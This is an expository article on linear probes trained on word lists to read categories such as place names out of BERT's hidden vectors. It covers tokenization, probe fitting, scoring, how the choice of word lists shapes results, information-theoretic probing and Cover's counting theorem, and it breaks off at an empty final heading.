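# Linear Probes Trained on Word Lists: What They Measure in Transformer Language Models

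## How a word-list probe works

A word-list probe is a small classifier that decides whether a word belongs to a category, such as place names, verbs or words for emotions, using only the numbers that a language model computes for that word. Researchers train these probes to find out what a model represents in its intermediate layers, where people can't interpret the raw numbers directly. The method needs a few hundred words, a publicly downloadable model and very little computing time. The hardest part is interpreting the percentage it produces.

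### From text to hidden vectors

Much of the work with these probes concerns BERT, a language model from Google, and its relatives. BERT is a transformer, a neural network that processes text in a series of similar steps called layers. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on books and Wikipedia. They chose 15% of the word fragments in a passage, hid most of those, and had the network predict the originals from the text on both sides. BERT-base, the smaller of their two main versions, has 12 layers.

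BERT processes text as wordpieces, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) explains how the splitting works. A program first cuts the text at spaces and punctuation. Then, for each word, it finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, removes it, and repeats the search on what remains. The surname "johanson" may become "johan" and "son", with the second piece marked as continuing a word.

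The tokenizer splits words without regard to meaning. In the toy vocabulary of Hugging Face's tutorial *WordPiece tokenization*, "hugs" becomes "hug" plus "s", although "hu" plus "gs" would cover it just as well. If any part of a word matches nothing in the vocabulary, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token. Two such words, each fed in alone, would give the model identical input.

The model then turns each wordpiece into a list of 768 numbers. At layer 0, the input embedding, this list is the sum of three learned lists: one for the wordpiece, one for its position in the text, and one that marks which of two sentences it belongs to (BERT can take sentences in pairs). Each of the 12 later layers recomputes the list for every wordpiece, using the lists of the wordpieces to its left and right. A hidden vector is the list for one wordpiece at one layer.

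BERT-base holds 13 hidden vectors for each wordpiece, one for the input embedding and one for the output of each of its 12 layers, and the usual software returns all of them, according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*. BERT also adds a marker at the start of every input and a separator at the end, each with 13 vectors of its own. A place name that is a single wordpiece, fed in alone, therefore yields 39 hidden vectors, of which a probe uses one.

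Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe give each word type (the word as a dictionary entry) one fixed vector, called a static embedding. The weakness of static embeddings is that "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Above layer 0, BERT's hidden vectors are contextual embeddings, which represent individual occurrences of a word and vary with the surrounding sentence.

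In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector changes with context in BERT and two other models. Ethayarajh compared the vectors of the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a dog on a road and in one about a dog with bacon on its back. The baseline without context was layer 0, where other words in the text have not yet influenced the vector. Vectors of the same word grew less alike towards the upper layers. After correcting for the tendency of all vectors in these models to point in similar directions, Ethayarajh found that a single fixed vector could account for, on average, less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors.

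A word list that labels "Toronto" as a place doesn't account for sentences where it means a team. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, followed the word through BERT-base in a sentence about a baseball player who had "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs. Classifiers that read only the lower layers labelled it a place. When the classifiers could also read higher layers, the label changed to organisation, which is correct because Toronto here means the team.

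### Fitting the probe

Suppose someone wants to know whether BERT-base represents place names. (This example and its results are invented.) They list 200 place names as positives and 200 other words as negatives. Their choice of negatives will greatly affect the score. They shuffle both lists and split the words into three sets, each half place names. They use 280 words to train the probe's weights, 60 validation words to choose settings such as how strongly to penalise large weights, and 60 test words only for the final score.

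Next, the words go through the model. The simplest method is to feed in each word alone, between the two markers, but this is an odd input for BERT, which Devlin and colleagues trained on long contiguous passages. The alternative is to run sentences containing the word through the model and average the word's vectors over them. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods across six languages on tasks such as judging how similar two words are. Averaging over sentences always did better than feeding in words alone, though on some tasks the gap was small. Ten sentences did nearly as well as a hundred. In one set-up, matching words between English and Finnish scored 0.486 with words alone and 0.503 with ten sentences, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

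Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found a larger effect of context with linear probes proper. They used the vectors of ten models to predict 58 features of words, such as how concrete or how pleasant people rate them. They fed in each word alone, inside a fixed question about its meaning, or in 50 sentences of web text. Context improved the predictions for every feature, and the 50 sentences worked better than the fixed question. The median R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the probe predicts, rose by 0.106. A poor score for words fed in alone may therefore reflect the lack of a surrounding sentence more than any gap in the model. The invented example still feeds in each word alone because that takes less work.

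A word that BERT splits has several hidden vectors at each layer, and the probe needs one. The common answer is to average them, so that a word with k wordpieces gets

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ) / k

Tikhomirova and Wulff do this, as do Vulić and colleagues, who also found that including the start marker and the separator in the average makes the result worse. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, instead take the last wordpiece of the word, while Devlin and colleagues took the first when they labelled names in text. For "johanson", the last piece is "son" and the first is "johan", so the choice could matter a good deal if the category is surnames.

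The researcher then picks a layer to probe. The method doesn't specify which one, so researchers normally fit a separate probe at each of the 13 layers and compare the probes.

The probe itself is usually logistic regression. For a word with hidden vector h it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of 768 weights, one for each number in h, and w·h multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products. The single number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function converts that total into p, a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the word is a place name. A total of 2 gives 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The probe classifies the word as a place name when p is above 0.5, which happens when w·h + b is positive. Geometrically, the words are points in a 768-dimensional space, and the probe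 is a flat boundary through it.

Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make the following loss as small as possible over the n = 280 training words:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 for a place name and 0 for any other word. The first part, the log loss, is larger for worse predictions and largest for confident wrong ones. For a place name, it is 0.11 when p = 0.9, 0.69 when p = 0.5, and 4.6 when p = 0.01. The second part, regularisation, is a penalty on large weights. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

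The penalty matters because the probe has 769 adjustable numbers and only 280 words to learn from. Without it, the fit could separate the words under almost any labelling, even a random one. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used Python implementation, applies regularisation by default, so researchers who don't mention it may well have used it. Some studies instead fit ridge regression, which uses squared error in place of log loss. Li and Subramani use it for classes of words, and Tikhomirova and Wulff use it for ratings.

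The loss has a single minimum, so the same words, layer and λ always produce the same probe. At that minimum, w is a weighted sum of the training vectors. Place names have positive weights, other words have negative weights, and the words with the worst predictions count most. All the probe's information about places comes from those 280 vectors and their labels.

The model stays frozen while the probe trains, so its own weights do not change. Tenney and colleagues explain that if training could change BERT's weights, it might rearrange BERT's vectors to suit the probing task. The score would then describe a different model from the one under study.

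### Scoring the held-out words

Accuracy is the share of test words that the probe classifies correctly. In the invented example, the probe correctly classifies 28 of the 30 place names and 26 of the 30 other words, so its accuracy is 54 out of 60, or 90%.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the success rate on positives and the success rate on negatives. Those are 93.3% and 86.7%, which average to 90% again, because the test set is half and half. The F1 score looks only at the positives. It combines precision (of the 32 words that the probe calls places, 28 are places, or 87.5%) with recall (of the 30 places, the probe finds 28, or 93.3%):

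F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 can all be 0.90 when the two groups in the test set are the same size, but they can differ widely when one group outnumbers the other. With 6 place names and 54 other words, a classifier that always answers "other" gets 54 of 60 right, an accuracy of 0.90. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as random guessing, and its F1 for place names is 0 because it never identifies one.

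### Origins, and four readings of 90%

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two studies from 2015, before BERT. In these, Köhn and Gupta and colleagues separately trained classifiers on static embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the same idea to image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers taking readings in many places at once, and made sure that the probes did not influence the network. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last stage they measured, with almost no increases along the way.

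They also probed a small digit-reading network before any training, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. So a high probe score doesn't by itself show that training shaped the vectors.

Soon after, Tenney and colleagues probed BERT with eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing), and found that basic grammar became readable at lower layers than most information about meaning. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) came closer to a word-list probe in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, which tested how well a word's broad meaning categories can be inferred from BERT's contextual embedding of it. The method has changed little since. Li and Subramani applied it to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, and Tikhomirova and Wulff applied it to models of up to 32 billion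 parameters.

What the researcher with the 200 place names may conclude from 90% is less settled. There are at least four ways to read the number:

- The words are separable. A flat boundary at this layer puts most of these place names on one side and most of these other words on the other.
- The category is readable. The boundary would also work for place names on nobody's list, and it would work because they are places, and not because of their spelling or how common they are.
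- The concept is detected in text. Run over ordinary sentences, the probe would respond where the writer refers to a place, and would stay quiet when "Toronto" is a baseball team.
- The model uses it. BERT's own predictions depend on the information that the probe picks up.

Each reading in the list claims more than the one before, and the 54 correct answers are direct evidence only for the first. Researchers often go further. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) probed image models in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* and explicitly took good separation as evidence that the model had learned the concept. Belinkov found that papers on language describe a good score as showing the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of the information, often without defining these terms. Some treated it as a sign of how the model performs its task. But the model and the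 probe are trained separately, for different tasks, and Tenney and colleagues warned in their BERT study that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

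## What a word list says about a concept

A researcher has to train a probe on examples of a concept rather than on the concept itself. In the invented test with BERT-base, the concept is whatever the researcher means by "place", and the list is the 200 place names and the 200 other words. The contrast is the difference between the two groups of vectors that most reduces the probe's loss, and the researcher doesn't choose it. If the names are mostly European capitals, the probe may learn something about capitals. If the other words are mostly verbs and adjectives, it may learn something about nouns. Accuracy on the 60 test words could be high in both cases, because the test words come from the same two lists and have the same imbalances.

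### The negatives set the question

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) gave this set-up a standard form for image networks. To study stripes, for example, a researcher collects photos of striped objects as positives and random photos as negatives, runs both through the network, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting vectors. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. In the place-name probe, that direction is the list of weights, w. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that a different draw of random photos gives a different direction.

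Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, measured how much a concept's direction in BERT varies with the choice of random negatives, using whole sentences instead of words. They took Wikipedia sentences about sport, fruit and motor vehicles, drew the negatives ten times for each topic, and compared the ten resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.59 for sport, 0.73 for fruit and 0.76 for motor vehicles. Tětková and colleagues consider this robust, and the directions are much closer than those for unrelated topics, which averaged 0.15. Still, 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees, though some of that is probably noise from fitting 768 weights to a few hundred examples.

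Changing the kind of negative examples changes the distinction a probe is trained to make, while redrawing random negatives does not. For example, a researcher could keep the same 200 place names and try three sets of negatives, each of a different kind.

A probe trained to separate place names from random words such as "table", "quickly" and "seven" could reach 90% accuracy without using any geography, because almost any property of place names distinguishes them from such words. The capital letter may be enough in a version of BERT that distinguishes upper and lower case. In other versions, the probe can still use the fact that place names are names.

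If the list contrasts places with other capitalised names, such as "Einstein", "Toyota" and "October", the probe can't pick out the places by their capital letters or by the fact that they are names. It has to use something that separates places from people, companies and months. This is closer to what most people would mean by asking whether BERT represents places.

When a probe has to separate countries, such as "Norway" and "Peru", from their peoples, such as "Norwegian" and "Peruvian", geographic information doesn't help because both lists contain it. The probe may use grammar or word endings instead. It could therefore score low even if the model represents geography very well.

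A researcher who has trained a place probe with random negatives can easily check what it learned by running it on "Einstein" and "Norwegian". If the probe classifies both as places, it has learned to recognise names. If it classifies only "Norwegian" as a place, it has learned something about geography, but not quite the concept of a place.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that a probe can often detect a concept without being trained on any examples of it. They worked with an image network and 148 kinds of object. For horses, they trained an ordinary probe, collected horse-free images that it wrongly classified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe with those images as the positives. Averaged over all 148 objects, these second probes reached 74% accuracy on real examples, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The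 directions of an object's two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for sink and toilet, which are different objects from similar scenes.

The 74% is somewhat inflated. The ordinary probe, which had seen horses, chose the misleading images, so some information about horses probably reached the second probe through that choice. But the experiment shows that a probe for a concept and a probe for the things that usually accompany it may differ in accuracy by only a few points.

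### Names, places, verbs and emotions

Ambiguous words cause trouble even when the negatives are well chosen, because a word list labels word types, and a word type can have several meanings. "Rose" is a name, a flower, a colour and the past tense of "rise". "Paris" is a city and a first name. In a version of BERT that ignores case, "Rose" and "rose" are the same input, so they have identical hidden vectors when each is fed in alone. A list with the name among the positives and the flower among the negatives would therefore give the same vector two opposite labels.

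Single-word names are especially ambiguous. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) collected the kinds of thing that each name refers to in Wikipedia links. "Brown" had ten, including a person, a place, a food, a colour and an ethnic group. "Smith" had seven. Full names such as "Patrick Rafter" usually had one. A researcher who uses only single words for convenience therefore gets more ambiguous names. Place names have the same problem, sometimes less obviously, as with "Friday", which is also the name of a mountain.

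Verbs are ambiguous in a different way, because whether a word is a verb can depend on the sentence. "Run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run". On its own, the word gives BERT no evidence either way. Averaging its vectors over many sentences doesn't solve this, because the average mixes noun and verb uses in whatever proportion those sentences contain. A list of verbs is therefore a list of words that are often verbs, and a test of whether BERT distinguishes verbs from nouns should instead label each occurrence of a word in a sentence.

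It is hard to decide which words belong on a list of emotion words. "Sadness" names a feeling, "damn" expresses one, and "funeral" refers to something that causes one. All three could reasonably be included, but a probe trained on one kind of word may not work on the others.

Existing lists often mix words that name an emotion with words that are only associated with one. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that psychologists use to count kinds of words in texts, has a category called Affect. According to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), it covers emotional tone as well as emotional content, with "happy", "hate", "love" and "wrong" as examples, though "wrong" doesn't name a feeling. For *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013), Mohammad and Turney asked large numbers of people which emotions they associate with a word. This criterion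 is broader still, since people may associate "tiger" with fear. A fear probe that responds to "tiger" is therefore correct if it is meant to detect any word associated with fear, but not if it is meant to detect only words that name it.

Mohammad and Turney anticipated ambiguity, so their lexicon has entries for more than 10,000 pairs of a word and one of its senses. Before rating the emotions, raters answered a question that showed them which sense was meant. A probe that uses only the word loses that information. The raters also disagreed considerably, so no probe can be expected to match their labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.62 on how negative a word is and only 0.45 on how positive.

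### Where the lists come from

Few researchers write their lists by hand. A common source is WordNet, a database in which linguists have sorted the senses of English words into a hierarchy. One sense of "apple", for example, is a kind of fruit, which is a kind of food. Because these probes are trained on words rather than senses, researchers have to convert WordNet's senses into a list of words, and they do this in very different ways.

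*Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* (2026) uses a simple method. For each of 16 categories, it collects everything below a starting point in the hierarchy, keeps single words of 3 to 14 letters, and retains the 250 most frequent. The resulting 2,964 words include ambiguous ones, and ranking by frequency makes the ambiguity worse because common words tend to have more senses than rare ones. A word that fits several categories goes to whichever is listed first, so whether "chicken" counts as an animal or a food may depend on the order of the categories.

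He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, filter more strictly. They assign a word to one of WordNet's 45 broad categories only if at least 60% of its senses belong there. The word must also have a form that is a single token for Pythia, the family of language models they study. They drop any category with fewer than 20 usable tokens, which leaves 35. Six of the ten dropped categories are groups of verbs, including verbs of emotion, which had 12 usable tokens, and verbs of weather, which had one. A verb like "run", whose senses spread over several groups, is likely to fail the 60% rule in every category. Strict filtering gives cleaner labels for an unrepresentative set of words, and a good score on that set doesn't carry over to the excluded words.

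He and colleagues use the entire remaining vocabulary as negatives, including the words of every other category. This is a broad contrast, much closer to comparing places with random words than to comparing places with peoples. Their probes take as input the fixed vector that Pythia uses to score each token as a possible next word. For the smallest model they studied, the median balanced accuracy was 0.874, up from 0.499 before any training.

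Tětková and colleagues resolve ambiguous words by hand. Their program links each WordNet entry to Wikidata, a public database, and asks the user to choose the intended sense. For "house", it offers a building, a television drama, a genre of dance music and the lower chamber of the US Congress. The program then collects Wikipedia sentences on the chosen topic. This fixes the sense, but the examples are no longer single words. Tětková and colleagues also considered having GPT-3 write the lists, but advised against it because its answers are not always reliable and can't be reproduced.

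Human experts also compiled LIWC, but they wanted word counts that reveal something about a writer's mood, motives or relationships. According to *SenteCon* (2023), the 2015 version has 6,548 words in 85 categories, 33 of them grammatical, and a word can belong to several. Because of LIWC's purpose, its achievement list includes words with little in common in meaning, such as "work", "bonus" and "beat". If a linear probe can't separate these words from others, the category may be the reason.

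Empath, an automatically built lexicon of 16,159 words in 194 categories, started from a few seed words per category and added words whose embeddings were close to them. A probe that separates an Empath category may partly be detecting the same closeness that put the words on the list. Some emotion lexicons also come from simple statistics over large collections of text (Mohammad, 2020, *Practical and Ethical Considerations*), while others record people's judgements. Both kinds are called emotion lexicons, so it helps to check which kind a study used.

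### Classes from Wikipedia links

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used Wikipedia's links to label words with all their meanings. An occurrence of "apple" counts as a food if it links to the page on the fruit, and as an organisation if it links to the page on the company. Their resource, WIKI-PSE, assigns a word to every semantic class that it has in at least one link.

The 34 classes, such as person, location, food, disease and language, are the broadest of the 113 types in an existing scheme. The finer types were left out as unreliable because they were assigned to the person rather than to each mention, so every reference to Karl Marx counted as both an author and a politician. The text contained 550 million words, all in lower case, so capital letters gave no clue to a word's class. About 276,000 words had at least one class, with an average of 1.24 classes each.

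The probing test used every word with more than one class and an equal number with exactly one, divided into 44,250 words for training and 44,250 for testing. Half the words in each set are ambiguous, and the average word has 1.75 classes. In the full vocabulary only about one word in six is ambiguous, so the test is harder than one on a random sample would be.

The vectors were static embeddings that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained on this text with two versions of word2vec. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each of the 34 classes, so "apple" should get a yes from both the food probe and the organisation probe. They pooled all the decisions into one F1 score, so common classes such as location and person count for more than rare ones such as colour.

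Logistic regression scored an F1 between 0.723 and 0.762, depending on the word2vec version and vector length. A small neural network, used as a nonlinear probe, scored between 0.773 and 0.797. Guessing classes at random according to their frequency scored 0.273, so most of the information was available to a linear probe. The nonlinear probe scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher throughout, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues concluded from this that linear classifiers are not enough for this kind of test.

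They then asked why some meanings were missed. One possibility is that a single vector can't hold several meanings. To test it, they replaced each linked word in the text with a word-plus-class token, trained one vector for "apple" as food and another for "apple" as organisation, and added the two together. One version gave the meanings equal weight, and another weighted them by how often they occurred. These are the F1 scores for the better version of word2vec, with vectors of 400 numbers:

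| Vector for each word | Logistic regression | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word vector | 0.762 | 0.790 |
| Sum of meanings, weighted by frequency | 0.717 | 0.763 |
| Sum of meanings, weighted equally | 0.814 | 0.844 |

The equal sum is also a single vector, and it did best, so one vector can hold several meanings. Ordinary vectors do worse because frequent meanings crowd out rare ones. The nonlinear probe's results are consistent with this. In ordinary vectors, its success at finding a class fell sharply once the class made up less than 30% of a word's occurrences, but with equal weights it still found about 90% of such classes. The absolute count also mattered, since all three kinds of vector did well when a word had occurred with a class more than about 20 times.

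A word listed for its rare meaning behaves much like a labelling error. If "Friday" is on a list of places, its vector will still mostly reflect the day of the week. The probe then either misclassifies the word or, if the word is in the training set, shifts its boundary to fit it.

Training word vectors on more text doesn't necessarily improve the results. On a subset of 13,000 test words with more meanings each, logistic regression scored 0.711 with the vectors trained on WIKI-PSE and 0.667 with public GloVe vectors, which were trained on much more text.

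A linear probe also predicted from the vector alone whether a word had one class or several, with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for a guess based on the word's frequency. Such a probe is a practical way to screen a list for ambiguous entries before using it.

All these results concern static embeddings. Zhao and colleagues later used WIKI-PSE to test BERT's contextual ones.

### Starting from BERT's own groupings

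Every list so far begins with a category that people thought of. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) instead began with the model's vectors and grouped them by similarity. They ran 250,000 news sentences through the case-sensitive version of BERT-base and kept the vectors of about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words and words that appeared more than ten times. An algorithm put each vector in its own group, then repeatedly merged the two groups whose union was most compact, until 1,000 groups remained.

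Three annotators examined 279 of the last layer's groups, using the sentences for context. They judged 243 meaningful and gave them 174 different labels. Many groups were more specific than any category on a standard list. BERT's vectors separated decimals used as percentages from decimals used for sums of money, and land animals from sea animals. Place names in Germany formed a separate group. Another group put "Moms" and "Granny" together with "Maid" and "housekeeper", a stereotype that a list of family words or of occupations would not have exposed.

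Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 groups with existing categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a group's occurrences fell into one category. Of the groups, 30% matched a part of speech, 23% a capitalisation category, 3.9% a WordNet category and 1.5% a LIWC category. A place-name probe can also use capitalisation when its negatives are random words.

There are several reasons to discount the last two figures, which look bad for word lists. One is the choice of layer. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise over all layers of seven models with a somewhat different selection of words. WordNet matched 11% to 21% of groups, depending on the model, and LIWC matched 5% to 16%. For the same version of BERT, 47.2% of groups matched a human category of some kind.

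A word list's coverage also matters. To find parts of speech, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier that labels every word in the text. For WordNet and LIWC, they looked words up in a fixed dictionary, which lacks most of the surnames and sports teams that often appear in the news. They also excluded common words, which a list like the one in *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* favours.

Grouping and probing test different things. The algorithm puts each occurrence in exactly one group based on all 768 numbers at once, while a probe can give each number any weight. German towns, Canadian cities and French villages may form three separate groups, but a flat boundary could still separate all three from everything else. A probe can therefore detect a category that has no group of its own. The mismatch does show that human categories are seldom the most prominent divisions in BERT's vectors.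 A probe that finds places has found a distinction the researcher chose, and the vectors would support many others.

The group labels can also mislead. Of the 174 labels, 152 describe meaning, but annotators had instructions to consider meaning first and grammar second. The words in a group of capitalised German surnames at the start of sentences share at least four properties, and a label can't show which of them led to the grouping. The number of groups was also a choice. Annotators judged that 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring groups would make sense merged, so a coarser grouping would have given a different and equally sensible set of concepts.

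Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, used ChatGPT to label 39,000 groups from five models, usually giving it only the words, without their sentences. Three people checked 269 of the labels for BERT and found 90.7% acceptable. They judged 75.1% of the acceptable labels precise, though they agreed only weakly about this (0.34 on the same 0-to-1 scale as before). ChatGPT's labels were better than the ones people had written for the same groups in 82 cases, equal in 121 and worse in 58.

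ChatGPT's mistakes tended to come from looking for shared meaning among words that were linked by grammar. For example, it described a group of third-person verbs as "Actions/Events in News Articles". Features such as spelling or abbreviation were the subject of 1.1% of its labels, compared with 16.7% of human labels. A prompt that asks about grammar can reduce the problem, and a 2026 model would presumably do better.

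For 21 of the 26 groups in which people had found no meaning, ChatGPT gave a name that Mousi and colleagues considered accurate. These names may reflect connections that the annotators missed. But a fluent language model can also produce a plausible heading for almost any handful of words. Testing ChatGPT on randomly drawn words would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Mousi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the new labels, and the probes scored very high. In one model, ALBERT, the probes for Spanish male names and for football teams and stadiums each scored 0.96. These scores are hard to compare with those for an ordinary word list, which is a much harder test because people compile it without looking at the model's vectors. The words in these groups were already close together in a model's vectors before anyone named the groups, so a boundary around them should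 be easy to find, at least in the model that supplied the group.

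## What it means for a concept to be linearly readable

Researchers who say that BERT "represents" places may mean any of three things. They may mean that some procedure, however complicated, could determine from a word's hidden vector whether the word is a place name. They may mean that a linear probe can do this. Or they may mean that BERT has a direction for places, so that moving a word's vector along it makes the word more place-like and changes nothing else about it.

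A category is linearly readable when a linear probe predicts it more accurately than suitable baselines do for words outside the probe's training set. The term means only that a linear probe can extract the category from the model's representations. For a word list, it is true almost by definition that the representations contain information about the category. Showing that the model represents the category as a direction requires evidence beyond the probe's accuracy.

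### The vector already contains the label

The argument about information comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. It starts from a definition. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a vector holds about a label, the natural measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label:

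I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the label, R is the hidden vector, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Half the words in the place-name example are place names, so H(T) is 1 bit, and R can contain at most 1 bit of information about T.

For a word list, the argument requires two premises. The first is that the word determines the label, which is true of any word list because the researcher gives "Toronto" the same label in every sentence. The second is that the vector identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different occurrences. They consider this assumption mild because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, though they ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer. If the assumption holds, there is a function they call id that recovers the word W from its vector.

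The last step is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data can lose information but never add any. The vector must therefore hold at least as much information about the label as the word that id recovers from it:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; id(R)) = I(T; W) = H(T) = 1 bit

So the vector contains the whole label. The same derivation works equally well for labels unrelated to geography, such as whether a word has "a" as its third letter or belongs to a set of 200 words picked by coin toss. It holds at every layer where different words have different vectors. The exceptions are words that BERT receives as the same input, such as "Rose" and "rose" in a version that ignores case.

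Pimentel and colleagues draw a practical conclusion that many researchers dislike. A probe's log loss on new data, in bits, gives a lower bound on the information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − log loss

A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the most accurate one they can train, however complex. For a word list, the perfect probe is a lookup table that maps each vector to its label.

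A lookup table is useless for a place name that isn't in it. The function id exists, but to learn it from examples, a probe would need every word in its training set. Researchers therefore usually reply to the information argument that probes measure how easily someone can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim but complain that researchers haven't defined "easily" rigorously. They don't attempt a definition themselves.

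Their experiment shows why ease matters. They trained neural-network probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's contextual embeddings and fastText's static ones. BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, because a BERT vector identifies the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Yet in six of the eleven languages the probes did worse with BERT. In Turkish they left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The information was in BERT's vectors, but probes with a limited training set couldn't extract all of it.

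Linear extraction is of particular interest because each layer of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the previous layer's vectors, as a linear probe does. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) note in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear accessibility lets the next layer use a feature efficiently. The next layer could therefore use a linearly readable category directly, though it may not.

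### Why a perfect fit on the training words proves nothing

The place-name probe could classify all 280 of its training words correctly no matter how they were labeled. Requiring w·h + b to equal 1 for every place name and −1 for every other word gives 280 equations in 769 unknowns. If the equations are independent, they have a solution for each of the roughly 2 × 10⁸⁴ ways to label the words, and each solution defines a flat boundary between the two classes.

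Cover's counting theorem shows how far this freedom extends. Thomas Cover set it out in a technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings of p points that a boundary with N adjustable numbers can separate. Now add a point. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass exactly through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so the labellings that double are C(p, N − 1) in number. Hence

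C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

A single point has two labellings, and applying the rule repeatedly from there gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

In a plane, the boundary is a line and N is 3, counting two weights and b. The formula gives 8 for three points, which is every possible labelling. For four points it gives 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a line cannot separate put one diagonal pair of corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

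For BERT-base, N is 769. With up to 769 words, the sum includes every term, so a flat boundary can separate any labelling. At 1,538 words (2N), the sum covers exactly half of a symmetrical row of binomial coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable. The share falls to about 6% at 1,600 words and about 0.004% at 1,700. A training set of 280 words is far smaller than the size at which a perfect fit would be surprising.

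The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which means roughly that no more of them lie in any flat slice of the space than have to. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition, and adds that if the points lie in a subspace, the theorem still applies with the subspace's smaller dimension. Word vectors have structure, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) confirms that points out of general position have fewer separable labellings. However, the structure would have to be drastic for the 280-word fit to be informative. Only about one labelling in a million would be separable if the vectors all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, but every labelling would still be separable if they spanned 279 dimensions or more.

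Cover also called a new point ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training data perfectly puts it in one class and another such boundary puts it in the other. With 280 training words in 768 dimensions, every new word in general position is ambiguous, so the training labels and the requirement of a perfect fit don't determine how any test word is classified. If the probe still gets 54 of 60 right, its success must come from two things that Cover deliberately left out of his analysis: words of the same category may cluster together, and the fitting procedure tends to produce some boundaries rather than others.

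Regularisation is one source of that preference. Without a penalty on large weights, the log loss has no minimum when the training words are separable, because doubling w and b for a perfect boundary always lowers it. The weights would grow for as long as the program ran, while their direction settled towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. With the penalty there is a minimum, and there

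λw = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

If λ is very large, the weights are tiny and every pᵢ is close to 0.5. If the list has as many places as other words, the right-hand side is about a quarter of the difference between the mean place vector and the mean vector of the other words. So the strength of the penalty determines where w falls between the widest-gap direction and the difference of the class means.

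The penalty doesn't change Cover's count, and a weakly regularised probe can still fit random labels perfectly. A strongly regularised probe may not, because fitting random labels tends to require large weights, while fitting a category that matches a broad difference among the vectors requires only small ones. How strongly a given λ regularises the probe depends on the scale of the vectors, so no standard value makes training accuracy trustworthy. The evidence has to come from test words, where a probe trained on random labels should score about 50% however well it fitted the training words.

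### Linear and nonlinear probes

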